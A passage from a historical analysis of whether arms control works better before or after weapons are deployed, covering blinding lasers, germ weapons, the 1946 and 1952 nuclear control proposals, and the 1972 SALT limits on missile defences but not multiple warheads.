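In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland drafted a resolution declaring that lasers meant to blind soldiers were contrary to the laws of war. They presented it at a conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes those laws. Most governments knew nothing about such weapons and regarded them as science fiction. The ICRC had no victims to cite, so it published a pamphlet that compared lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

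Early in 1995 arms makers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people, which made it harder for officials to dismiss the problem as distant. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development, though most laser programmes of the time seem to have been aimed at optical equipment rather than eyes. The American defence department, which had opposed a ban, then changed its position and cancelled its research programme. States adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 110 members as of July 2024.

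Strictly speaking, the ban was reactive because prototypes already existed, but it came before any army had deployed the weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), an essay on the organisation's blog, argues that the best time to regulate is when a battle-ready version seems imminent and the danger no longer looks abstract. The lasers fit that argument well, but the balloons do not, because several powers became less willing to accept a ban as useful aircraft came closer between 1899 and 1907.

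The outcomes probably differed because aircraft promised much greater military advantages. The protocol prohibits only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, and lasers that guide weapons or measure distance. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban succeeded partly because it was narrow. It left armies with another way to disable an enemy soldier, so each state had little to lose if a rival cheated. The timing also helped, since the Soviet Union had dissolved four years earlier and rivalry among the great powers was unusually mild.

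### Germ weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention came after the capability existed, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already developed germ weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, after concluding that they had little use on the battlefield. The convention went further than the Geneva Protocol by prohibiting states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons.

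The Soviet Union joined the convention while it was building a second generation of germ weapons. Scharre and Lamberth describe a massive and highly secret programme that continued into the 1990s. Much of the work took place in nominally civilian institutes under an organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

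The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. An earlier ban would have been no easier to check.

American leaders acted as if they were in an assurance game, with little to gain from germ weapons even if the Soviet Union gave them up, while Soviet leaders acted as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government knew the other's payoffs, and an observer in 1972 might reasonably have concluded that neither superpower wanted the weapon.

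Scharre and Lamberth still count the bans on biological and chemical weapons as two of the most successful ever, because most states have complied with them. That is a fair judgement for the world as a whole, but the Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain both main rivals for about twenty years, while the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

### What makes a weapon easier to ban

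Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts at arms control from ancient Hindu law to the present. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained states in developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon, and they allow for partial success. They derive two conditions for success from these cases. Arms control must be desirable, meaning that states think a weapon's horrors or dangers outweigh its military value. It must also be feasible, which depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can keep to it, whether they can tell if others are doing so, and how many states have to agree.

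They find that complete bans have usually lasted better than rules about how to use a weapon. Between the world wars, for example, states tried to limit which targets submarines and bombers could attack, but these limits collapsed in combat. Complicated rules have worked mainly in peacetime agreements between two parties, such as the American and Soviet missile treaties. A limit's legal status seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. In wartime, states hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

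They expect early bans to meet less resistance inside the armed forces. But a government doesn't know how useful a new weapon will be and may be reluctant to give it up. The weapon's horrors may also become clear only after somebody uses it. They recommend that early rules prohibit an intention, such as blinding people, and leave out technical details that may change.

Watts looks for qualities of the weapons themselves that make states accept or resist regulation. He proposes six:

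- effectiveness, which he considers probably the most important;
- novelty;
- deployment, or how far armies have adopted the weapon;
- medical compatibility, meaning whether army doctors can treat the wounds by their usual methods;
- disruptiveness, or the weapon's power to upset the military or social order;
- notoriety among the public.

He finds that a weapon's novelty has had mixed effects on whether states accept limits. They were surprisingly willing to accept early limits on aerial bombing and on chemical and biological weapons, but resisted them on nuclear weapons, submarines and blinding lasers. Whether lasers belong in the second group depends on how resistance is measured, since the ban took nine years of campaigning but then held.

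Watts finds that states have been somewhat more willing to restrict weapons they have not yet deployed, and have resisted bans on widely deployed ones for long periods, though not always permanently. But he calls the causal link "tenuous", because states are unlikely to develop or deploy a weapon that plainly violates the laws of war. If so, the same objection could explain both why armies never adopted a weapon and why governments agreed to ban it. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his factors to a technology that was still emerging and expected states to resist regulation, above all because nobody knew how effective the technology would be.

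The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof studied only bans. By Scharre and Lamberth's account, she lists eight factors: whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, whether it has proved useful, whether it is the only means to some end, whether the ban is narrow and clear, whether an earlier rule exists, whether campaigners and the public support the ban, and how many and which states join. Her list doesn't include whether the weapon is new or has already been deployed, but both can matter indirectly, because a weapon that nobody has used has not proved useful. An earlier rule usually helps a later one, unless the technology has become more useful in the meantime, as aircraft did after 1899.

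All three explanations give great weight to military value, which is hard to measure independently of the outcome. Gas seemed of little use in 1899, Germany hoped in 1915 that it would break the stalemate, and by 1939 it again seemed of little use. A historian who knows how a ban turned out can easily choose the estimate that fits. Scharre and Lamberth also illustrate their factors with the same cases they drew them from, so those cases cannot serve as an independent test.

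### Does acting early help?

In the simple count, five of seven early limits held, compared with four of nine later ones. That difference is too small to mean much. If the nine successes were scattered at random among the sixteen agreements, the early group would contain at least five of them about 29 per cent of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats the agreements as independent. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets built on the declaration of 1868, and the landmine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible.

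A list of signed agreements also leaves out the proposals that failed. Scharre and Lamberth name seventeen years between 1874 and 1938 in which leading military powers met to discuss arms control, and only three of those years appear in the table. Early failures include a Russian proposal in 1899 to ban submarines and an American one in 1952 to forgo the first test of a hydrogen bomb. Counting these two, five of nine early attempts succeeded. Later failures include rules on air warfare drafted in 1923, an American plan of 1932 to abolish bombers, and the proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Counting these three lowers the later success rate to four of twelve. Without a full list of proposals, nobody can calculate the success rate of either group.

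Lists of treaties also leave out cases where states held back without one. Scharre and Lamberth cite the United States and the Soviet Union refraining from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. This overstates their restraint, since both countries tested anti-satellite weapons. Still, some omissions from the lists make arms control look less successful than it was.

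None of the seven early agreements limited something that the rival powers strongly wanted when they signed, and this is the most important qualification to the five successes. Demand rose afterwards in two cases, balloons and gas, and both limits failed. Three of the five successes banned nuclear weapons from places where states had not put any, and left states free to keep them on land, at sea and in aircraft. The only early bans on a kind of weapon that held were those on explosive bullets and blinding lasers, and armies had good substitutes for both.

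Rivals accepted limits on weapons they valued, such as battleships and intermediate-range missiles, only after both sides had deployed them. Those limits lasted for years. The 1972 limit on missile defences, which is not in the table, comes closest to an exception, although the Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow.

Some older cases suggest that whether a state has a rival can matter more than whether it restricts a weapon early. In 1523 Henry VIII of England restricted guns to people with an income of at least £100 a year. When he went to war with France in 1543, he reversed the policy and allowed any male aged 16 or over to have one. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried firearms in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After the Tokugawa rulers had unified Japan and faced almost no foreign or domestic threat, they let production fall to a few hundred guns a year.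 Firearms remained marginal there for about 250 years, until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Samurai culture also favoured the sword, but Scharre and Lamberth regard the lack of enemies as decisive.

An early rule that fails can still be useful later. The air-warfare rules of 1923 never came into force, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s. By 1977, when states agreed on detailed rules about attacking land targets from the air, 78 years had passed since the balloon declaration and bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

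The table suggests that rivals can agree to limits before deployment when they expect to lose little by them, and that such limits can last if the weapon does not become much more valuable. It contains no case in which rivals gave up a weapon before deployment when both expected it to be decisive, but too few attempts are on record to prove that such an agreement is impossible.

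## Why did early attempts to control nuclear weapons fail?

American scientists and officials twice proposed to stop a nuclear arms race early. In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had yet built, once an international authority controlled the technology. In 1952 a government panel suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union both refrain from testing a hydrogen bomb, which neither had yet demonstrated. Many people in both governments expected these weapons to be decisive, so the two cases test early limits harder than seabed bases or blinding lasers do.

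A few people had wanted to start sooner. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away from their meeting wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy might start a race. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame secrecy for much of the delay that followed. So few people knew about the bomb that serious planning began only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb that same month.

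The 1946 proposals came after the United States had used nuclear weapons but before the Soviet Union had them. This difference caused much of the trouble.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American position on controlling atomic energy. The committee gave the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied most of the physics. They finished their plan in March, and it appeared as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

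The consultants agreed unanimously that outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to look for cheating would not work. Most of the steps that turn uranium into fuel for a power station also turn it into material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. A single uranium-enrichment plant of the type then in use might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual scientists as well as meters and accounts. The consultants doubted that able people would want such work. They also thought that an agency that only policed others would fall behind the science and be unable to search for plants that used methods it didn't know about.

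The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so controlling it would be enough. Inspection would also be simpler, because if only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing the ones on its territory.

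Under the plan, national laboratories and power stations would receive "denatured" fuel, which the consultants hoped would be very hard to turn into bombs. Other scientists attacked this idea soon after the plan became public, and Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix that later experience did not support.

The consultants insisted only that the Authority take control of raw materials before its other main tasks. They left most of the schedule to negotiation, including the date on which the United States would stop making bombs. They thought the order of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the plan but would make no difference to whether it worked. Yet they also required that, if the plan failed, a country like the United States should be "in a relatively secure position, compared to any other nation". A Soviet reader could hardly miss that this would leave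 the Soviet Union less secure than the United States.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to deliver other people's proposals, and he revised them. His best-known addition was a demand for swift penalties for violators, with no veto to protect them. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council. Baruch made the demand in his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

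The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe count several more. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies and insisted on a survey of uranium deposits at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could learn where the Soviet deposits were and then abandon the plan, having given up very little. But the consultants had also put raw materials first, so the problem predated Baruch.

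The argument over the Security Council veto took a lot of time and probably mattered less than either side claimed. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was essential, so he could no longer easily concede it.

### Who goes first?

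Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that reversed the order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys uranium and takes control of it | States ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months |
| Later | The Authority takes over dangerous plants, and the United States shares its knowledge in stages | States agree on ways to check compliance |
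| American disarmament | After controls are working | At the start |
| Position if the plan collapses halfway | The United States still has bombs; the Soviet Union has revealed its uranium and perhaps halted its programme | The United States has no bombs; the Soviet Union may have kept working in secret |

The American and Soviet governments both officially wanted a world without national atomic bombs, but they disagreed about which of them the limit would bind first. The American plan would have restrained the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb, while the United States kept its own bombs until it felt safe. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States while Soviet scientists still had time to finish a bomb. Each government put its own largest concession last, when it would know whether the other had kept its word.

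Some concessions would also have been irreversible. The United States could rebuild a bomb it had dismantled, but it could not take back knowledge it had shared with Soviet scientists. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country as much as one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb. Baruch warned that once the Authority had plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the uranium survey, because the information it gave inspectors could also help American bomber crews.

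Simultaneous steps might have helped, and a State Department plan of December 1945 allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But nobody could have said when each side had gone halfway, because the two sides were not exchanging comparable things. The Americans could count their bombs, while the Soviet Union would have been giving up a secret programme whose progress outsiders could only guess at.

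The Soviet position softened a little. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traces the change through cables from Stalin's files. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser complained that his delegation looked as if it opposed all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. The Soviet Union would still have had a veto in that system.

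At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked further progress, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The consultants had expected the American monopoly to erode over five to twenty years, but it ended less than three and a half years after their report. Bush and Conant's guess of four years was almost exactly right, counting from the first American test.

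### Could the 1946 talks have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments had incompatible expectations and clashing interests around the world. By mid-1946, in their account, American officials had given up hope of agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union was doing the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme.

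Private Soviet statements support this. In October 1946 the diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A recollection written so long afterward is not strong evidence by itself, but it fits with the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb, which continued throughout the talks. According to Holloway, the cables show that Stalin followed the negotiations closely, but he could have done so without believing an agreement was possible, or even wanting one.

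None of this shows how Stalin would have answered a better offer. According to the Department of Energy history, American officials never considered concessions on the overall plan. But an offer that would have satisfied both sides is hard to describe. Stalin would have needed some assurance against the American bomb during the transition, and the United States could have given complete assurance only by disarming early. American officials would not do that while they relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe.

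### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which contemporaries called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Physicists had studied the idea since 1942 without making it a priority. The 1946 consultants wrote that nobody would be able to sustain fusion on Earth in the foreseeable future. Their plan would still have prevented a hydrogen bomb, because a country without uranium could not make the atomic bomb needed to set it off.

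The Soviet test of August 1949 led Edward Teller and others to demand an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. At the end of October, all eight members present advised against a crash effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, partly in the hope of setting an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test without inspectors, and that it already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if the Soviet Union cheated.

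A book review in The New York Review of Books calls this the "neglected alternative" and compares it to a ban on thermonuclear tests. The United States would have sought an agreement first and developed the bomb only if that failed. Neither camp pursued the idea. Oppenheimer and Conant wanted no hydrogen bomb at all, while Teller and his allies wanted one whatever the Soviet Union did.

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. According to a State Department official, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and ended the meeting within minutes. Fear of the Soviet Union sped up the weapon's development but not agreement on controlling it.

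In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked practical, and the United States scheduled a test in the Pacific for 1 November 1952. The State Department had by then appointed a panel on disarmament that included Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency. According to the department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), one member asked on 6 May about a "standstill" agreement that would freeze both sides' forces. Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, replied that such an agreement would be nearly impossible, because negotiators would have to define categories of weapons and decide what counted as equal training and replacements.

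Towards the end of the meeting, Bush suggested a much narrower agreement: the United States would promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Americans would find out whether the Soviet government kept its word without anyone having to inspect Soviet territory.

The panel recommended postponing the test, but senior officials rejected the idea. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, reportedly wanted any papers on it destroyed. The test took place as planned, three days before a presidential election, and produced an explosion equal to about ten million tons of TNT. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller device that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb.

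### Why a test was easier to monitor than research

A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground and, if it happens in the open air, scatters radioactive dust that winds carry across borders. An American aircraft picked up such dust over the North Pacific within days of the Soviet test in 1949. Bush later argued that an agreement to stop testing would have been self-policing, because each side would have known at once if the other broke it.

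An inspector could have walked through a laboratory without learning that its physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb. Teller and Ulam's advance was an idea, and physicists checked it with calculations in laboratories that also designed ordinary atomic bombs. But governments could not rely on such a new kind of weapon without testing it, so a test ban would have stopped the United States and the Soviet Union just short of the capability, even if their scientists continued theoretical work.

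It would also have left them free to prepare. A government could have built a device in secret and exploded it whenever it chose. The other side would still have had time to respond. American officials in 1952 expected about 18 months between a successful test and the first usable weapons. The United States would already have had its own device ready to fire.

Defining a hydrogen bomb would have been harder. The Soviet device of August 1953 exploded with a force of about 400 kilotons, less than an ordinary atomic bomb the United States had tested the previous November, so the size of the explosion alone could not have shown whether the Soviet Union had broken its promise. Scientists could have learned more from the dust, but the two governments would have needed to agree beforehand on how much fusion was too much. A ban on all nuclear tests would have avoided this argument, but it would also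 have halted work on atomic bombs. The two countries did not accept even a partial ban until 1963.

### Did the United States miss a chance in 1952?

McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later President Kennedy's national security adviser, thought it may have. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, he observed that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the hydrogen bomb. The historian Barton Bernstein examined the 1952 proposal in *Crossing the Rubicon: A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?* (1989).

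The main argument for attempting a halt is that failure would have done the United States little harm. If Truman had postponed the test and the Soviet Union had still gone ahead in August 1953, the United States would have lost about nine months and could then have tested its own, more advanced device. If both countries had kept to the halt, neither would have had bombs that could destroy the largest cities with a single explosion. But Truman's advisers did not know in 1952 how far the Soviet programme had got, so they could not have estimated the delay at the time.

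Soviet evidence suggests that American restraint would probably not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on one since 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who led the design of the device tested in 1953, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building it, and that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was not privy to Stalin's diplomacy, however, and Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test. If both sides had been holding back then, his successors would have had to decide whether to continue. They tested the Soviet device that August, but because the United States had already tested its own, this doesn't show what they would have done if it had held back.

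An offer in 1952 to halt hydrogen bomb development would have avoided the worst difficulty of 1946, the argument over who should disarm first. Neither country had a hydrogen bomb, so both could have stopped on the same day. The Soviet Union might still have objected that a halt would preserve the large American lead in atomic bombs, the same lead that reassured Fermi and Rabi. American officials also believed they were ahead in the race for the hydrogen bomb, which gave them less reason to accept a halt.

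### Secrecy, inequality and distrust

The 1952 proposal came before anyone had demonstrated the weapon it was meant to control, but it never reached Moscow and so got less far than the 1946 proposal, which came after its weapon had been demonstrated. This suggests that bad timing was not the main reason for failure, and that acting before a capability exists is not enough. The comparison is imperfect because by 1952 American troops were fighting Soviet allies in Korea and the two governments trusted each other even less.

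Secrecy did more damage to the second attempt, in 1949 and 1950, than to the first. Only a few people took part in the debate for most of that time, and Bundy points out that even the fact that Americans did not yet know how to make a hydrogen bomb was too sensitive to discuss in public. Few outsiders could have pressed for an offer they had never heard of. The American plan of 1946 was public and popular, but it still failed. Secrecy had affected that attempt earlier, by delaying serious planning until after Hiroshima.

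The inequality between the two countries best explains the quarrel over the order of steps in 1946. If both had possessed ten bombs, they could have destroyed them two at a time. But neither side would have known whether the other was hiding an eleventh, and Stalin would still have refused to admit inspectors he could not control. Distrust was present in both attempts, and the evidence from Moscow suggests that it would have defeated most versions of the 1946 plan. There is less evidence about 1952. A test ban required much less trust, but the United States never proposed one, so nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it.

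## Why did the 1972 agreements limit missile defences but not multiple warheads?

Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union helped defeat the early proposals on nuclear weapons, but the two governments signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had opened in November 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set tight limits on weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of each side's long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile send warheads to several separate targets. The United States was already fitting them to its missiles, and the Soviet Union soon did the same.

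The same leaders dealt with missile defences and multiple warheads in the same years, often in the same meetings, so general hostility between the superpowers cannot explain why they limited only missile defences.

### Why the two technologies worried each side

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had much reason to strike first. A good missile defence could change this. If a country could shoot down most of the missiles that survived its attack, it would have less to fear from retaliation.

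MIRVs created a similar danger. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one enemy missile in its silo, so an attacker uses up at least as many missiles as it destroys. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a history based mainly on American archives, cites an official calculation from June 1969 that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight accurate warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against American land-based missiles. The United States had 1,054 of these missiles, so the Soviet Union could aim about three warheads at each silo. In a crisis, both sides would have a reason to fire before they lost their missiles on the ground.

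Work on each technology also encouraged work on the other. A large number of warheads can overwhelm a defence with few interceptors, so a country facing a missile defence has a reason to build MIRVs. President Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, and the Soviet Union began building defences around Moscow in the summer of 1966, so American planners were probably preparing for a defence they expected. Kieninger, who gives both dates, oversimplifies when he writes that the Moscow defences triggered the programme. The planners also liked MIRVs because adding warheads was a cheap way to increase firepower.

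### The limit on missile defences

The Soviet Union at first resisted American offers to stop the race. In 1964 it rejected a freeze that would have left it permanently behind. In the summer of 1967, Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, for talks on strategic weapons, but Kosygin kept changing the subject. The United States already had 1,054 land-based launchers, and the Pentagon had estimated in December 1966 that the Soviet Union would have at most about 550 by mid-1968. Kieninger concludes that Soviet leaders wanted to reach parity before they negotiated. They built quickly, signalled in June 1968 that they were ready to talk, and were close to parity when Richard Nixon became president in January 1969.

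Nixon's Safeguard plan called for twelve missile defence sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, this vote affected how Pentagon leaders viewed a treaty. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a far better defence than any Soviet one. But Congress had authorised only two sites, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to a similar number. The State Department also wanted a treaty, because its officials thought missile defences were dangerous whoever owned them.

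In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two missile-defence bases. The Soviet delegation accepted the principle almost at once, but the treaty took another two years. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, refused to sign a separate agreement on defences in 1970 because he wanted to use it to extract limits on Soviet missiles. When Congress seemed willing to pay for more bases after all, the Pentagon demanded four American bases for every Soviet one, though American negotiators later came down to two for one. Nixon and Kissinger eventually concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits.

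By 1972 the Soviet Union had a missile defence around Moscow, while the United States was still building its first bases beside its missile fields. The treaty allowed each country two sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two governments reduced this to one site each. The United States opened its remaining base, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months.

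The treaty also covered weapons that neither side had deployed. It barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. This is one of the few cases in which rivals restricted a future weapon that influential officials on one side wanted. As a concession to those officials, the treaty allowed research short of testing and let either country withdraw if it judged its "supreme interests" to be at stake. The American officials who hoped to build a better defence one day had insisted on the withdrawal clause.

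President Reagan's administration tested the treaty's limits in the 1980s with its Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on advanced defences. The treaty survived until North Korea and other smaller states seemed likely to acquire long-range missiles. President Clinton tried and failed to get Russia to amend it, according to Eric Edelman's 2021 essay for CSBA, an American defence think tank. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and it did so in June 2002. The limit had lasted thirty years, more than ten of them after the Soviet Union dissolved.

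### The failure to ban multiple warheads

The easiest way to stop MIRVs was to stop the flight tests. American intelligence analysts reported in July 1968 that they could detect such tests but could not later distinguish a missile with several warheads from one with a single warhead. Satellites could photograph a silo but not what was under the missile's nose cone. Once a country had finished testing, its rival could verify a ban only by inspecting the missiles, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors.

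There was little time to negotiate a ban on testing multiple warheads (MIRVs) before the United States deployed them. According to a press article, *Are SALT 2 Treaty Critics Realistic?*, US flight tests began in August 1968 and ended in June 1970, when the first MIRVs were also deployed. State Department experts had suggested a ban on testing new weapons in January 1967, when it would still have been anticipatory. Johnson hoped to open talks in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia prevented them. Nixon then took most of 1969 to work out his position. The first full round of talks began in April 1970, 20 months after the first test and two months before deployment.

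Gerard Smith, the head of the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the Senate both urged Nixon to move faster. In June 1969 Smith proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing the number of launchers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. By then the United States had made only seven MIRV test flights of its main land-based missile and had scheduled another 21. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary, and Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviet delegation. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a non-binding resolution urging an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

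That month each government proposed a MIRV ban that the other was almost certain to reject.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |
| Likely effect | The United States keeps a nearly finished weapon in reserve; the Soviet Union cannot develop one | The Soviet Union catches up in testing; the United States cannot build the weapon it has tested |

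Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American proposal to fail. They wanted to satisfy Congress without giving up MIRVs, and they knew that the Soviet Union would refuse inspections. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) lists further conditions that Moscow was unlikely to accept, including dismantling early-warning radars. Kissinger also had a military reason to keep MIRVs, since the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year and extra warheads would offset them.

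The Soviet proposal was hardly more serious. Satellite images could not show what a factory was producing, so the United States could not have checked the ban on production. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger joking that it was smart of him to suggest banning something that only the Americans had. Kieninger thinks Nixon missed a unique chance to stop MIRVs in 1969, but he acknowledges that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's plan. A test ban would have left the Americans with some experience of MIRVs and the Soviet Union with none.

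### Soviet MIRVs and American regrets

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States 1,710. Nixon's officials defended this difference by counting warheads. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, told Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the American missiles amounted to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. The American total would have been only 1,710 if each missile had carried a single warhead.

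Kissinger assured senators that month that the United States would keep its lead in warheads during the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. But *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) listed criticisms that officials could expect, including that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in missile numbers.

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. According to a White House paper in the Ford Library's *NSC Meeting, 9/14/1974* (1974), the Soviet programme had moved faster than the United States had projected in 1972. Soviet missiles were also larger than American ones and could carry heavier payloads. The Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. According to *Reflections The SALT Process*, an essay by a former American official, the number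 of Soviet warheads more than doubled between the first agreement and 1979, and the American number rose steadily.

The American government now wanted to limit MIRVs. In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he offered to let the Soviet Union have more missiles if the United States could have more MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits.

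An October 1974 options paper for a new agreement, in the Ford Library's *NSC Meeting, 10/18/1974* (1974), warned that equal numbers of launchers alone could lead to a "massive technological arms race" in features such as MIRVs. That November, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. A budget projection in the Ford Library shows that the United States had planned 1,450 such missiles by 1983, so the ceiling reduced its plans by only 9 per cent. These figures became the basis of the SALT II treaty, which the two countries signed in June 1979 but the US Senate never approved.

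Kissinger came to at least partly regret the decision of 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk quotes him telling reporters on 3 December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". It also quotes his 1979 testimony that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. The official record of those hearings, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), lists him as a witness on 31 July.

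Documents from the time make Kissinger's regret about MIRVs look less like hindsight. On 13 July 1970 he explained to Nixon in a memo that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. In April 1973 he warned Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. He had evidently thought about the consequences, but he seems to have expected the American lead to last longer.

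### What explains the different outcomes?

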